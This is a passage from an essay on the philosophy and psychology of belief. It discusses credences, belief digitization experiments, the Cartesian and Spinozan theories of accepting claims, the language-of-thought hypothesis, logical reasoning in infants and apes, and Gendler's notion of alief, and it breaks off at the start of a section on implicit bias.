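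In Yang and Shadlen (2007), monkeys had to learn what different shapes indicated and combine the evidence from several of them. The activity of neurons in the parietal cortex, which includes the area Kiani and Shadlen studied, reflected the adding and subtracting of this evidence. So the mechanism isn't limited to uncertainty from blurry or noisy perception. But the monkeys were still using the evidence to make an immediate choice. If Sydney has believed since she was six that sugar is bad for teeth, her belief can't consist of some neurons having fired at a raised rate ever since. If she also has a lasting degree of confidence in it, her brain must store that confidence in some other way, which these experiments didn't test for.

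### Samples instead of probabilities

A brain might also behave as if it had probabilities without having any. Adam Sanborn and Nick Chater argued in 2016 that the brain draws samples instead of representing or calculating probabilities. On their account, it generates possible situations one after another, and the likelier ones come up more often. Suppose Sydney wonders whether there will be beer left after her party, and she imagines five ways the evening could go. If there is beer left in four of them, she will be fairly confident. Each imagined evening either ends with beer or doesn't, and her brain doesn't represent the number 0.8 unless she counts.

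Sydney's judgments would obey the rules of probability if she drew endlessly many samples, but with only five they often won't. If 80 per cent of the evenings she might imagine end with beer, the chance that all five of her samples do is 0.8⁵, or about a third. When all five do, she may feel certain although her evidence doesn't justify it.

Sanborn and Chater wanted to explain why people are so bad at questions about probability when models based on ideal probabilistic reasoning predict so well how people see and move. One well-known mistake is to judge that two things together are more probable than one of them alone. A mind that judges probabilities by drawing samples can easily make this mistake. Suppose Sydney brings five evenings to mind to judge whether there will be beer left, and another five to judge whether the guests will go home early and leave some beer. If the mention of guests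 going home early makes her think of more evenings with leftover beer, her second count may be higher than her first, although the second outcome can't be more probable.

Both the population code and the sampling theory can explain graded confidence, so a monkey or a person acting with the right amount of caution doesn't settle which is correct. There is also a more general objection to inferring credences from behaviour. Bayesian models describe a system as having degrees of belief and revising them by the rules of probability. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Bayesianism*, researchers who use these models want an empirically successful description of how the system makes inferences and decisions. Such a description may fit the behaviour without matching the mechanism that produces it. For example, a fielder can get to where a ball will land by running so that the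 ball seems to climb at a steady speed. A physicist could predict his path from the equations for a falling body, but the fielder doesn't need to solve them.

When a Bayesian model fits someone's choices, we can conclude that she takes uncertainty into account, but not that she has a separate credence for each proposition. Kiani and Shadlen's recordings are more informative than choices alone because they show a quantity in the brain that varied with the monkey's caution. But a graded quantity that guides one choice between two targets is much less than the complete set of credences that Ramsey and de Finetti described.

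### Treating the likeliest answer as certain

People readily report degrees of confidence about many things, but they don't always use them. This can lead to large mistakes when one uncertain conclusion depends on another.

Suppose Sydney comes home and finds the kitchen light on. She is 65 per cent confident that her flatmate left it on and 35 per cent confident that his brother did. If it was her flatmate, there is a 20 per cent chance that the beer is gone. If it was his brother, the chance is 80 per cent. The probability that the beer is gone is therefore

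0.65 × 0.20 + 0.35 × 0.80 = 0.13 + 0.28 = 0.41

But she may decide in the first step that it was her flatmate, and forget about his brother in the second. Her calculation then amounts to

1 × 0.20 + 0 × 0.80 = 0.20

which is less than half the correct figure. The brother's habits also make no difference to this answer. He could be a teetotaller or certain to drink everything in the house, and Sydney would still say 20 per cent.

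To test whether people keep track of probabilities, psychologists can vary what would follow from the less likely hypothesis and see whether people's predictions change. Johnson, Merchant and Keil (2020) did this in eight studies in *Belief digitization*. Participants acknowledged that the less likely hypothesis had some chance of being true but ignored it when they made predictions. "Digitization" refers to digital signals, which are on or off, in contrast to signals that vary smoothly.

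The researchers had presented some of the studies earlier, in *Predictions from Uncertain Beliefs* (2015). In one story, juga snails cause a lake to lose both its sculpin fish and its crayfish, scuta snails cause it to lose only the sculpin, and aspera snails only the crayfish. Crescent Lake has lost both, so it might have juga snails or the other two kinds together. Most people prefer the simpler explanation, juga snails. Participants also read whether bacteria "occasionally" or "usually" spread in a lake with each set of snails, then estimated the probability that bacteria had spread in Crescent Lake.

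In the first experiment, participants only chose an explanation. In the second, they gave each explanation a percentage, and participants who never rated the simpler explanation lower gave it 66 per cent on average and the other 34. In experiment 3A, Johnson and colleagues removed the puzzle about fish and told people that the lake had, for example, a 65 per cent chance of containing one kind of snail and a 35 per cent chance of containing another. In experiment 3B, they also explained that "occasionally" meant about 20 per cent of the time and "usually" about 80. The average estimates, in per cent, were as follows.

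| Experiment | "Occasionally" for both causes | "Usually" for the likelier cause only | "Usually" for the less likely cause only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51 | 72 | 49 |
| 2 | 60 | 71 | 59 |
| 3A | 66 | 71 | 61 |
| 3B | 34 | 65 | 48 |

In the first three experiments, people gave higher estimates when the likelier cause usually led to bacteria, but not when the less likely cause did. They answered as if they had ruled out the less likely cause, although participants in the second experiment had just given it a chance of about a third.

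In experiment 3B, people did take the less likely cause into account. With probabilities of 65 and 35 per cent, the correct answers were 20, 59 and 41. People's estimates rose by 14 points when the less likely cause usually led to bacteria, but they should have risen by 21. So people know that the less likely cause matters, and they take some account of it when they have all the numbers in front of them. Johnson and colleagues suggest that participants may have treated this version as a maths problem instead of forming beliefs as they ordinarily do.

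Vague wording weakens the other experiments. In experiment 3A, people put the chance of bacteria at 66 per cent even when bacteria spread only "occasionally" whichever snails the lake had. Changing the effect of the likelier snails raised this estimate by only 5 points, so a perfect reasoner who understood the words in the same way would have raised it by only about 3 points for the less likely snails, which would be hard to detect. The researchers also calculated how much each participant's estimate should have moved, given their other answers. The evidence that estimates moved less than this was strong in experiment 3A but weak in experiment 2. The case for digitization therefore depends more on the same pattern appearing in different tasks than on any one of these results. Gregory Murphy and Brian Ross had already found the pattern in 1994, when they showed people shapes drawn by different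 children. People were only about 60 per cent confident that Bob had drawn a new triangle, but they predicted its colour from his drawings alone.

Johnson and colleagues think the cause is a limit on how many hypothetical situations people can imagine at once. People seem to pick the likeliest possibility, rather than one at random as they would if they drew a single sample in Sanborn and Chater's theory. If each participant had imagined one lake at random, with the likelier snails coming up about two-thirds of the time, the other third would have imagined the less likely snails. The average estimate would then still have risen, but it didn't.

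This is close to what Staffel describes. Someone can report a 65 per cent chance of rain and then, when she wonders whether the roads will be slippery, simply assume that it will rain. But the experiments show only that people take something for granted while they make one prediction. Participants who had ignored the second kind of snail still thought that it might be there, and would presumably have said so again if asked. The standard picture requires beliefs to last longer than that, because Sydney is supposed to believe that there is beer in the fridge even while she is asleep.

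### Can people understand a claim without believing it?

In those experiments, people had to weigh two explanations, but many beliefs form more simply, when someone hears or reads something and accepts it. Psychologists name the two main theories of how this happens after René Descartes and Baruch Spinoza.

On the Cartesian theory, a person first understands a claim and then accepts it, rejects it or suspends judgment. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that on this theory accepting and rejecting are both controlled and use similar, if not identical, processes. On the Spinozan theory, people believe a claim as soon as they understand it. This acceptance is automatic and can happen even when they aren't paying attention, but rejecting the claim afterwards takes attention and working memory. The Cartesian theory therefore predicts that tired or distracted people will have as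 much trouble accepting claims as rejecting them, while the Spinozan theory predicts that they will believe claims they would otherwise reject.

Daniel Gilbert, Douglas Krull and Patrick Malone tested the Spinozan theory in 1990 by interrupting people. Participants read statements about the meanings of unfamiliar words, such as "A monishna is a star", and a moment later learned whether each statement was true or false. On some trials, they then had to press a button when a tone sounded. Later they had to say which statements had been true. The interruptions made no real difference to their memory for the true statements. But participants correctly identified only about a third of the false statements when interrupted, compared with a little over half otherwise, and they more often mistook false statements for true ones. The theory predicts this result if the interruptions stopped people from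 rejecting what they had already accepted.

In 1993 Gilbert, Malone and Romin Tafarodi got a similar result when they asked participants to recommend a prison sentence for a robber. Participants read a report of the robbery with the false statements in a different colour. Those who had to watch for certain digits while they read recommended about eleven years if the false statements in their report made the crime look worse, and about six if they made it look less serious. Those who could concentrate recommended nearly the same sentence in both cases.

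Uri Hasson, Joseph Simmons and Alexander Todorov suspected that the result depended on the statements. Learning that a monishna isn't a star tells you almost nothing about monishnas, so there is little to remember, but learning that a stranger doesn't own a phone tells you something unusual about him. In 2005 they reported that interruptions did not harm memory for false statements of the more informative kind. If rejecting a claim always took an extra, fragile step, the interruptions should have harmed memory for these too.

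Lena Nadarevic and Edgar Erdfelder tested a related prediction in 2013. If people accept every claim by default, as the Spinozan theory holds, they need to mentally tag only the false ones. On the Cartesian theory, they would tag both true and false claims. Participants read trivia statements from three sources, one always right, one always wrong, and one right half the time. Those who knew this before reading were better than the others at remembering which statements came from the always-right and always-wrong sources, but no better at remembering which came from the third. They also remembered truth and falsity equally well, even after a week. Nadarevic and Erdfelder concluded that the Cartesian theory, but not the Spinozan one, could explain these results.

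Chris Street and Alan Kingstone pointed out another problem in 2017. People who have lost track of whether a statement was true, but have to answer "true" or "false", must guess, and "true" is a sensible guess because most of what people tell one another is true. When Street and Kingstone let participants say they were unsure, the bias towards "true" disappeared. On their view, distracted people remain undecided and, if forced to answer, use whatever they know about the situation. An experiment that accepts only two answers will make everyone look decided, so it can't show whether belief is all-or-nothing.

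In his dissertation, *The Architecture of Belief* (2010), Mandelbaum defends a very strong form of the Spinozan theory, on which people can't even contemplate a proposition without believing it. A Spinozan can say that the contrary experiments measure what people remember or judge only after they have had time to reject a claim, and that a quick rejection might leave no sign of the earlier acceptance. If claims are easier to reject when their falsity is informative, people may reject such claims before they are interrupted.

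This reply is coherent, but it weakens the original evidence for the theory. That evidence came from the same sort of delayed test, so if a good memory for false statements doesn't count against the theory, a bad memory for them can't count for it as strongly as Gilbert thought. Even if people do briefly accept everything they hear, Mandelbaum and Schwitzgebel would still disagree about whether such a short-lived state is a belief. The Open Encyclopedia entry, which Mandelbaum co-wrote in 2025, still lists the choice between the two theories as an open controversy. There is better support for the weaker claim that people who are short of time or attention often end up treating what they have heard as true. That claim is also compatible with the Cartesian theory.

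### Two ways of representing the same thing

These findings are evidence against the view that people have only yes-or-no beliefs, because the monkeys' caution and the participants' percentages both require some way of representing that one thing is more likely than another. They are also evidence against the view that people reason with their credences whenever they have them, because someone who says 66 per cent but predicts as if she had said 100 isn't using her credence to make the prediction.

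In *Belief In Psyontology*, Weisberg (2020) concludes from a survey of cognitive psychology that people have both full beliefs and credences. He denies that talk of believing or not believing is a loose way of describing credences. Digitization fits this dualist view well, since participants had a graded opinion about the snails but based their prediction on an all-or-nothing one.

A philosopher who thinks that credence is basic could reply that the participants had only credences and rounded them off to make the sum easier, as a shopper might treat £4.99 as £5. To decide between the two accounts, we would need to know whether the rounded-off answer lasts. It looks like a separate mental state if people store it, draw further conclusions from it later and find it hard to reconsider, but like a shortcut if it disappears as soon as they have made the prediction. The 2015 experiments ended with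 the prediction, so they didn't test whether the answer lasts.

The answer probably also depends on what the belief is about. *Intellectual humility and probabilistic belief* contrasts the belief that bribery is immoral, which people naturally express as a yes or no, with the belief that a Democrat has an 80 per cent chance of winning the next election. How people express their beliefs is only weak evidence of how they store them, but a theory based entirely on beliefs about elections and moving dots might well miss something about moral beliefs.

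Nagel (2018), in *The Psychological Dimension of the Lottery Paradox*, argues that the paradox arises because people can represent and reason about the same facts in different ways. Sydney, for example, can think of her lottery ticket as one of a thousand, each equally likely to win. It then seems wrong to conclude outright that her ticket will lose. But when she works out whether she can afford next month's rent, she leaves the prize out of her sums, as if she had already lost. Her credence that the ticket will lose is 0.999 both times. If she believes it will lose when she is doing her sums, but not when she is thinking about the draw, then no fixed threshold of credence can separate what she believes from what she merely thinks likely.

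## Does the mind store what it believes as propositions?

Sydney knows her way around town, including that the bakery is north of the park. A street map contains that information too, although the sentence "the bakery is north of the park" isn't printed on it. The content of a representation is the information it carries, and its format is the kind of structure that carries it. A sentence can report the map's content correctly even though the map isn't made of sentences.

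The same is true of much simpler things. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that line up with the Earth's magnetic field. In the northern hemisphere, the magnets guide them downwards, away from surface water, which has too much oxygen for them. Fred Dretske's theory implies that the magnets represent the direction of safer water. We can put that into words, though the bacteria have no language. Dretske didn't think they had beliefs.

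When philosophers say that the content of Sydney's belief is a proposition, they leave open how her brain stores it. Fodor's claim that the brain stores beliefs as sentences in a language of thought is much stronger, and it could be false even if everything Sydney believes is a proposition.

### Thoughts made of parts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an imaginary organism that enters state alpha when P is true and state beta when P and Q are both true. Alpha and beta have nothing in common inside the organism, although what they represent overlaps. Fodor gave two reasons to think that human thoughts aren't like this.

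One reason to think the mind stores beliefs as propositions is that thought is productive, meaning there is no obvious limit to how many different things a person can think. Sydney has probably never wondered whether elephants despise bowling, but she understands the idea at once. Suppose she can think about 1,000 things and 100 relations between them. She can then form 100 million thoughts (1,000 × 100 × 1,000) of the type "this elephant despises that bowler" from only 1,100 parts. If thoughts had no parts, she would need a separate state for each one.

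Thought is also systematic. Anyone who can think that Sydney admires her flatmate can normally also think that the flatmate admires Sydney. We would expect this if the two thoughts consisted of the same parts in a different arrangement. If they shared no parts, we would expect to meet people sometimes who could think one but not the other.

Sentences are also productive and systematic, and Fodor concluded that thoughts have the structure of sentences. The argument gives good reason to think that thoughts have parts, but other things with parts, such as maps, can be productive and systematic too. Someone who can draw a map with a river north of a mountain can also draw one with the mountain north of the river, and she could map any number of landscapes.

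### Six signs of a language of thought

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town* (2022), accept this point about maps. They rest their case on six more specific properties:

1. Discrete constituents: there are separate parts for a thing and for each of its features. We can delete "square" from "that is a pink square object" and leave the other words alone. In a picture of a pink square, the same patch of ink shows both the colour and the shape.
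2. Role-filler independence: a symbol for Sydney stays the same whether she admires someone or someone admires her, and the role of admirer stays the same whoever fills it.
3. Predicate-argument structure: the format applies a predicate to a subject, as in "Sydney is tall", and the result is true or false.
4. Logical operators: there are symbols for "not", "and", "or" and "if".
5. Inferential promiscuity: the mind can use the representations in reasoning automatically, without the help of a natural language such as English.
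6. Abstract content: a symbol can mean "bottle" without representing any particular shape or colour.

A format needn't have all six properties to count as a language of thought. The hypothesis is that they tend to occur together, so a system that has some of them probably has others. This is testable, because having separate parts for colour and shape doesn't guarantee having a symbol for "not". It is also harder to refute than a hypothesis that required all six, since a system could lack one or two and still count.

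Quilty-Dunn and his co-authors look for the six properties where speech is least likely to be involved, such as in vision. When people follow a moving object with their eyes, their visual system keeps a temporary record of it, called an object file. Robert Gordon and David Irwin found that people who had seen a picture of an apple on one of these objects later responded faster to the word "apple" on the same object. They found no such benefit for words that merely go together, like "bread" and "butter". So the file seems to contain something that means "apple", and not just a picture of an apple or a set of associations. This is good evidence of abstract content, but object files are short-lived, and the experiments give no sign that they contain an "or" or a "not".

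For logic, they turn to the quick, automatic judgments of adults. Consider this argument:

- All birds fly.
- Penguins are birds.
- Therefore, penguins fly.

People take longer to judge "penguins fly" unbelievable when it follows from the premises they were given than when it doesn't, even if they are asked only about believability. People showed the same sensitivity to logic in other experiments while having to remember something else. They seem to notice what follows from what without trying.

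However, the participants had just read the premises in English, so their minds may have got the logical structure from the sentences. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that people can't be talking themselves through the problem, since inner speech needs the working memory that the extra task uses up. That is a fair reply to the objection about inner speech, but reading a sentence can still give people a structured representation that they wouldn't otherwise have had. To rule this out, researchers have to test creatures that have no language.

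### Reasoning about cups

Sydney knows the bottle opener is in the drawer or the dishwasher. She finds it isn't in the drawer and concludes it's in the dishwasher. Logicians call this inference a disjunctive syllogism. If babies or apes make this inference, they might have mental symbols for "or" and "not" without having the words.

Nicolò Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues tested infants of 12 and 19 months in *Precursors of logical reasoning in preverbal human infants* (2018). The infants saw two objects, such as a snake and a ball, disappear behind a screen. A cup then scooped up one of them, but the infants couldn't see which. When the snake came out from behind the screen, they could work out that the ball was in the cup. At that moment their pupils dilated and their eyes moved towards the hidden object, much as adults' did. They also looked longer if the cup turned out to contain the snake.

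Jasbi and Frank (2019) replied that an infant who was only keeping track of objects would react the same way. She might remember that there was one snake and one ball, and match the ball to the remaining place when she saw where the snake was. She would never have to think "it is the snake or the ball". A study by Roman Feiman, Shilpa Mody and Susan Carey makes this reply more plausible. They showed 15-month-olds that one of two containers was empty and asked them to find the toy. The infants chose the empty container half the time. 17-month-olds did better, but many children that age already understand "no".

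Great apes often pass the test with two cups, but they might simply be avoiding the cup they know is empty. Mody and Carey therefore designed a harder test with four cups. The experimenter hides one sticker in the first pair of cups and another in the second pair, then shows that one cup is empty. The cup paired with it must contain a sticker, while each cup in the other pair has a 50 per cent chance of containing one.

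The three possible strategies lead to different results. A child who thinks only "maybe here, maybe there" about each cup has three possible cups left, so she will pick the certain one a third of the time. A child who reasons by disjunctive syllogism will always pick it, unless she gets distracted. Brian Leahy and Carey suggest that young children and animals instead guess one location for each sticker and treat the guess as a fact. They correct their guess about the first pair if it was wrong, then choose at random between the two cups they take to be certain, so they pick the cup that really is certain half the time. Two-and-a-half-year-olds and chimpanzees do choose it about half the time.

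Some animals have done better. A grey parrot called Griffin chose correctly on nearly every trial and beat five-year-old children, though he had learned some English words in the laboratory. Some baboons also did better than chance after finding an empty cup. But *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive "Or" Relations*, a commentary on the baboon experiment, points out that the baboons could infer that the food was in cup B if it wasn't in cup A, but not that cup B was empty if they had found the food in cup A. A disjunctive syllogism doesn't require this second inference, since "A or B" can be true when both parts are, but a baboon that understood the game should have been able to make it.

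Jones and Call (2025), in *Contrasting two versions of the 4-cup 2-item disjunctive syllogism task*, tested 19 great apes and then checked whether the successful ones were using a shortcut. A five-year-old orangutan gave the most impressive performance, in the version where apes chose two cups, one after the other. When her first cup had food in it, she moved to the other pair on 17 of 19 occasions, and when it was empty, she did so on only 1 of 13. But she could have been following the rule "after a win, switch pairs; after a loss, stay". In a second experiment, Jones and Call sometimes hid both pieces of food in the same pair, where the rule gives the wrong answer. The apes that had done well before no longer did better than chance on the ordinary trials, and the orangutan made some of the mistakes that the rule predicts. This counts against flexible logical reasoning, although the mixture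 of trials may have been too much for the apes to track.

Even clear success would not show whether an animal stores its beliefs as propositions. In *Chimpanzees (Pan troglodytes) recognize that their guesses could be wrong* (2024), chimpanzees chose one of two cups and then saw what was in the other. They could keep their choice or swap it for a smaller piece of food, and they swapped more often after seeing food in the other cup. So they understood that what was in one cup depended on what was in the other. A chimpanzee could do this with a symbol for "or", or with a degree of confidence that starts at 0.5 and changes to 0 or 1 when the other cup is opened. In either case, we would describe the chimpanzee as knowing that the food was in one cup or the other.

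### Maps, magnitudes and patterns

Several philosophers, including David Lewis, David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, have argued that the mind could store beliefs in something like a map. Suppose Sydney believes that a mountain is 15 kilometres north of a river that runs from west to east, and that the coast is 40 kilometres north of the river. There is also an oasis on the river, 15 kilometres east of the point due south of the mountain. She then learns that the mountain is really 20 kilometres north of the river. If she has a mental map, she moves the mountain and several other facts change with it:

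| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mountain to river | 15 km | 20 km |
| Mountain to coast | 25 km | 20 km |
| Mountain to oasis | about 21 km | 25 km |
| Direction from mountain to oasis | south-east | slightly further south |

If she has a list of sentences instead, changing one sentence leaves the others as they were, and she has to infer each new distance. People often seem to adjust many beliefs at once without that effort, which supports the map view.

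But people also fail to adjust their beliefs, and this is hard to explain if beliefs are stored as maps. Lewis said he once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east–west, that the nearby railway ran roughly north–south, and that the two were roughly parallel. No single map can show all three. A defender of maps can say that Lewis had several, but then she has to explain how he used them together and why correcting one didn't correct the rest. A list of sentences can easily contain inconsistent beliefs, since any sentence can stand next to any other.

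It is also hard to make a map vague. "There are some lakes east of the mountain" leaves open how many lakes there are and what shape they are, but someone who draws them has to choose their number, shapes and positions. And it's unclear how a map would represent the belief that bribery is immoral. Elisabeth Camp accepts that people can think with maps, but argues that maps aren't propositional in format, because they combine their parts by position instead of applying predicates to subjects.

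A simpler format is an analogue magnitude, a quantity in the brain that grows with whatever it represents. It would explain why people can tell 8 dots from 16 at a glance about as easily as 16 from 32, but struggle to tell 15 from 16. It could also represent a degree of confidence, as the firing of neurons seemed to do in Kiani and Shadlen's monkeys. But a single quantity has no parts to rearrange, so it can't capture the difference between Sydney admiring her flatmate and the flatmate admiring her.

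The brain might also spread each representation over many neurons and use the same neurons for many representations. Such distributed patterns can change a little at a time, which suits beliefs that people acquire gradually, like the child's half-belief that Daddy is a doctor. But it is difficult to keep track of who does what to whom. Suppose a network represents Sydney by the activity of two units, (1, 2), and her flatmate by (3, 1). If it adds the patterns to represent one of them admiring the other, it gets (4, 3) whoever admires whom.

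Paul Smolensky worked out a general solution, and a simple case of it needs only two more units. Let the first two units hold the sum as before, and let the other two hold the admirer's pattern minus the pattern of the person admired:

- Sydney admires her flatmate: (4, 3, −2, 1)
- Her flatmate admires Sydney: (4, 3, 2, −1)

Another part of the network can identify the admirer by adding the second pair to the first and halving the result. In the first case this gives (1, 2), which represents Sydney.

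Quilty-Dunn and colleagues object that networks of this kind only simulate putting parts together, because the original elements don't keep their identity. It is true that Sydney's pattern doesn't appear anywhere in those four numbers. But if the network can recover it whenever it is needed, it isn't obvious what a mind would lose by working this way. (Nor does recovering a proposition from the activations of a language model settle what format the model uses.)

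In *The computational and the representational language of thought hypotheses*, Chalmers separates two claims that are easy to confuse. The representational claim, which he traces to the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, is roughly that thoughts are structured. The computational claim, which he attributes to Fodor, is roughly that thinking consists of manipulating symbols. Chalmers rejects only the computational claim, and he thinks Quilty-Dunn and colleagues defend the representational one. The distinction matters for the little network because it represents who admires whom in a structured way without having a separate symbol for either person.

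Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that the mind uses images, maps and magnitudes as well as sentence-like representations. They argue only against theories that try to do without a language of thought. This seems sensible, but it means we can't use their evidence to determine the format of any particular belief. Sydney might store the way to the bakery as a map and the wrongness of bribery as a sentence, and we would use the word "believes" for both.

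### How many beliefs does Sydney have about the planets?

Sydney believes that there are fewer than nine planets, fewer than ten, and so on without end. If every belief were a stored sentence, she would need an infinite memory. Limiting the list to a million sentences wouldn't help much, because she would need another million for the number of days in a week and another million for the number of her flatmates.

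The usual reply is that such beliefs are tacit, meaning that she can quickly derive them from the stored one. But quickness is a matter of degree. She can see at once that there are fewer than nine planets. She might need a moment to agree that there are fewer than the square root of 100, and would probably want a pencil to decide whether there are fewer than 2,021 divided by 43. There is no natural point at which she stops believing these things and is merely able to work them out. This doesn't refute the idea of tacit belief, since many useful categories have blurred edges, but it is awkward for anyone who also holds that belief is all-or-nothing.

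The reply also makes it less clear what a belief is. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science uses the example that Ronald McDonald was never president of the United States. You had probably never considered this, but you would have agreed if asked. You may have already believed it, or you may only have been ready to believe it.

A representationalist could say that until the question comes up, Sydney is only ready to believe that there are fewer than a thousand planets. This keeps the rule that every belief is a stored representation, but it is odd to deny that Sydney already believes it. If the representationalist says instead that Sydney believed it all along, then a belief can consist in being ready to agree and to draw conclusions, which is what dispositionalists say about every belief. The representationalist can reply that Sydney is ready to agree only because Sydney has stored something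 else. That may be true, but then the stored representation explains why Sydney has the belief and isn't the belief itself.

In other cases, nothing suitable is stored at all. Dennett described a chess program that almost always tries to get its queen out early. This tendency isn't written in any of the program's instructions and can't be quickly derived from them. It is a side effect of many separate strategies. Few people would say a chess program has beliefs, but a person's behaviour might show a similar pattern. Suppose Sydney always lets other people speak first, shares her worries with nobody and checks every promise twice. We might say she believes that people are unreliable, even if she has never thought so and has no stored sentence from which it follows.

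Fodor responded by narrowing the claim, holding that a belief needs an explicit representation only when it causes a thought or an action. If Sydney buys a pack of ten stickers for a model of the solar system because ten is more than eight, then something in her head represented that fact when she chose the pack, but nothing had to represent it before then. This is reasonable, but the theory now describes what happens when people think, and no longer says that each thing they believe is stored as a separate item. Even "there are eight planets" may not be stored, since Sydney may have memorised only the names from Mercury to Neptune and count them when somebody asks.

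Maps only seem to avoid the problem. One diagram of the solar system with eight planets shows all these facts at once, but a map can also show more than its owner believes. Sydney's mental map of the town may place her dentist closer to the zoo than to the library. If she has never noticed this, it would be strange to say that she has always believed it. So the defender of maps also has to separate what Sydney can easily read off her map from what takes effort, and this distinction is no sharper than the one between quick and slow derivations.

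### Propositions as measurements

The sentence "The temperature in Sydney's kitchen is 20 degrees Celsius" grammatically relates the kitchen to a number, just as "Sydney believes that there is beer in the fridge" relates Sydney to a proposition. But the number 20 isn't an object in the kitchen. Paul Churchland drew attention to this parallel in *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind* (1979), and Robert Matthews built a theory on it in *The Measure of Mind* (2007). On their view, we use propositions to pick out states of mind, much as we use numbers to pick out temperatures.

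Numbers can describe temperatures because relations between numbers match relations between temperatures. A hotter room gets a higher number, so we can learn about the rooms by doing arithmetic. Propositions are also related to one another, since some follow from others and some are inconsistent. If Sydney's states of mind tend to cause each other in matching ways, we can predict what she will think next by working out what follows from "there is beer in the fridge". She doesn't need a proposition inside her for this, and Frege's puzzle about how a mind could grasp an object outside space and time disappears. The argument from grammar, that Galileo must be related to some object because there is something he believes, also loses its force as evidence about his brain.

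Some features of a scale don't correspond to anything in what it measures. A room at 20 degrees Celsius isn't twice as hot as a room at 10 in any interesting sense, since in Fahrenheit the two rooms are at 68 and 50. Nor does the temperature have two parts because we write "20" with two digits. Similarly, the words "beer" and "fridge" in our report of Sydney's belief might not correspond to separate parts of the belief.

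Propositions might also be more than a way of measuring beliefs. Thoughts are systematic in a way that temperatures are not, and if people who can think that Sydney admires her flatmate can always think the reverse, the parts of the proposition probably match something in the mind. Physicists can explain why a single number works for the temperature of a gas by describing how its molecules move. We also need an explanation of why propositions work as well as they do for people, and a language of thought would be one. So the measurement view doesn't refute Fodor, but it does mean that he has to rely on experiments and on arguments like the one from systematicity, rather than on the way we talk about belief.

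We can state the conditions under which numbers are a suitable measure of temperature and length, but the view has no full equivalent for propositions and belief. The closest is probably Ramsey's proof that orderly preferences determine a person's credences, but real people's preferences are not that orderly. People also miss many consequences of what they believe, so the relations between propositions only roughly match the relations between people's thoughts. The match also depends on how we define propositions. If a proposition is a set of possible worlds, as Stalnaker holds, then "1 + 1 = 2" and "the cosine of 0 is 1" are the same proposition, because both are true in every possible world. A child can believe the first without having heard of cosines, so sets of possible worlds are too coarse to distinguish these beliefs, unless we accept Stalnaker's view that mathematical beliefs are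 really about sentences.

Much of the standard picture survives if propositions are only a measure. Sydney's belief can still be true or false, she can share it with her guests, and it can cause her to walk to the fridge, just as a kitchen's heat can melt butter even though the number that measures it can't. But it no longer follows that she has a separate item in her head for each thing she believes, and it is less certain that she always believes something definite. Suppose two people agree that salmon are fish, but one of them thinks whales are fish too. It is hard to say whether they have exactly the same belief about salmon. On the measurement view, we can use the same proposition for both and accept that it leaves out some differences between them.

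We think Sydney's kitchen has a single temperature partly because a mercury thermometer and an electronic one give the same reading there. We can also take two readings of what a person believes, one from what they say and one from what they do. If the two readings differed on whether Sydney thinks there is beer in the fridge, no single proposition would be the right measure of her state of mind.

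## Does a single state do everything belief is supposed to do?

On the standard picture, the belief that makes Sydney say there is beer in the fridge also guides what she does, infers and feels. Usually all of these agree with what she says. But people sometimes say one thing and do, infer or feel another, without lying or changing their minds. Philosophers disagree about nearly every such case, because one can usually explain it either by adding a second mental state alongside the belief or by keeping the single belief and attributing the mismatch to something else.

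### Fear on a glass floor

In 2007 a walkway with a glass floor opened at the Grand Canyon. It extends 70 feet from the rim, about 4,000 feet above the bottom. A reporter saw one visitor clinging to the side with one hand and to a security guard with the other. Gendler (2008), in *Alief and Belief*, argues that people who walk to the middle must believe that it will hold them, since nobody with the slightest doubt would step onto it. But she argues that they are also in another state, which she calls alief, with a content something like "Not a safe place to be! Get off!!"

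A typical alief links a representation (of a cliff edge), a feeling (fear) and a readiness to move (backwards). Something in the person's surroundings or thoughts sets off all three, whether or not she notices. An alief activates behaviour directly, as Gendler (2007) wrote in a draft of the paper, whereas a belief normally needs a desire before it moves anyone to act.

Gendler rejects several other explanations. The frightened visitor isn't trying to fool anybody, and she isn't deceiving herself, because she readily says that the floor is safe. She isn't worrying about a small risk either, just as a man who shrieks at the green slime in a horror film doesn't leave the cinema feeling lucky that it stayed on the screen. People can also act this way without forgetting what they believe. Gendler once left her wallet at home and borrowed cash from a friend at a conference. While explaining that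 she didn't have her wallet, she began searching her bag for it to put the money away.

The psychologist Paul Rozin found stranger cases in the laboratory. In one experiment, people saw sugar go into two bottles, then chose which to label "sugar" and which "sodium cyanide". They were reluctant to eat sugar from the "cyanide" bottle. In a follow-up, that bottle's label read "not sodium cyanide, not poison", and people were still reluctant to drink Kool-Aid sweetened with its sugar, though less so. Someone who believed this label, or even just imagined that it was true, would have had no reason to hesitate, so the word "cyanide" seems to have affected them despite the "not". Gendler concludes that people can alieve something without accepting it as true in any way, even in imagination.

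Kwong (2012) argues in *Resisting Aliefs* that many of Gendler's cases don't require a new state, because ordinary beliefs and desires can fully explain them. For instance, people in another of Rozin's experiments who were reluctant to eat fudge shaped like dog faeces may simply have expected it to be unpleasant and wanted to avoid that. Thompson warns in *Believe It or Not* that the reasons for adding one belief-like state are equally good reasons for adding many more. Another possible objection is that an alief is just a thought, a feeling and an impulse that happen to occur together. Gendler replies that needing three words to describe a state doesn't show that it is a mixture of three others.

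The glass walkway threatens the standard picture less than it first appears to. The visitor says that the floor is safe, would bet on it, and walks on it. Only her stomach and leg muscles react as if it were unsafe, and few philosophers ever thought that belief fully controlled those. Gendler introduced alief to save belief, because if alief explains the flinching, belief can still explain the rest. This defence is harder to maintain if alief also affects whom a person hires or sits next to.

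### Associations or unconscious beliefs?

Some people who sincerely say that all races are equal still react less warmly to black people than to white people. Psychologists call whatever lies behind such automatic reactions an implicit attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicit Bias* names the Implicit Association Test (IAT), which Anthony Greenwald and colleagues introduced in 1998, as the best-known way of measuring one. Participants use two keys to sort faces and words on a screen. In one round, white faces share a key with pleasant words, and black faces with unpleasant words. Another round reverses the pairings. Someone who is faster with the first pairing gets a score that indicates a bias against black people.

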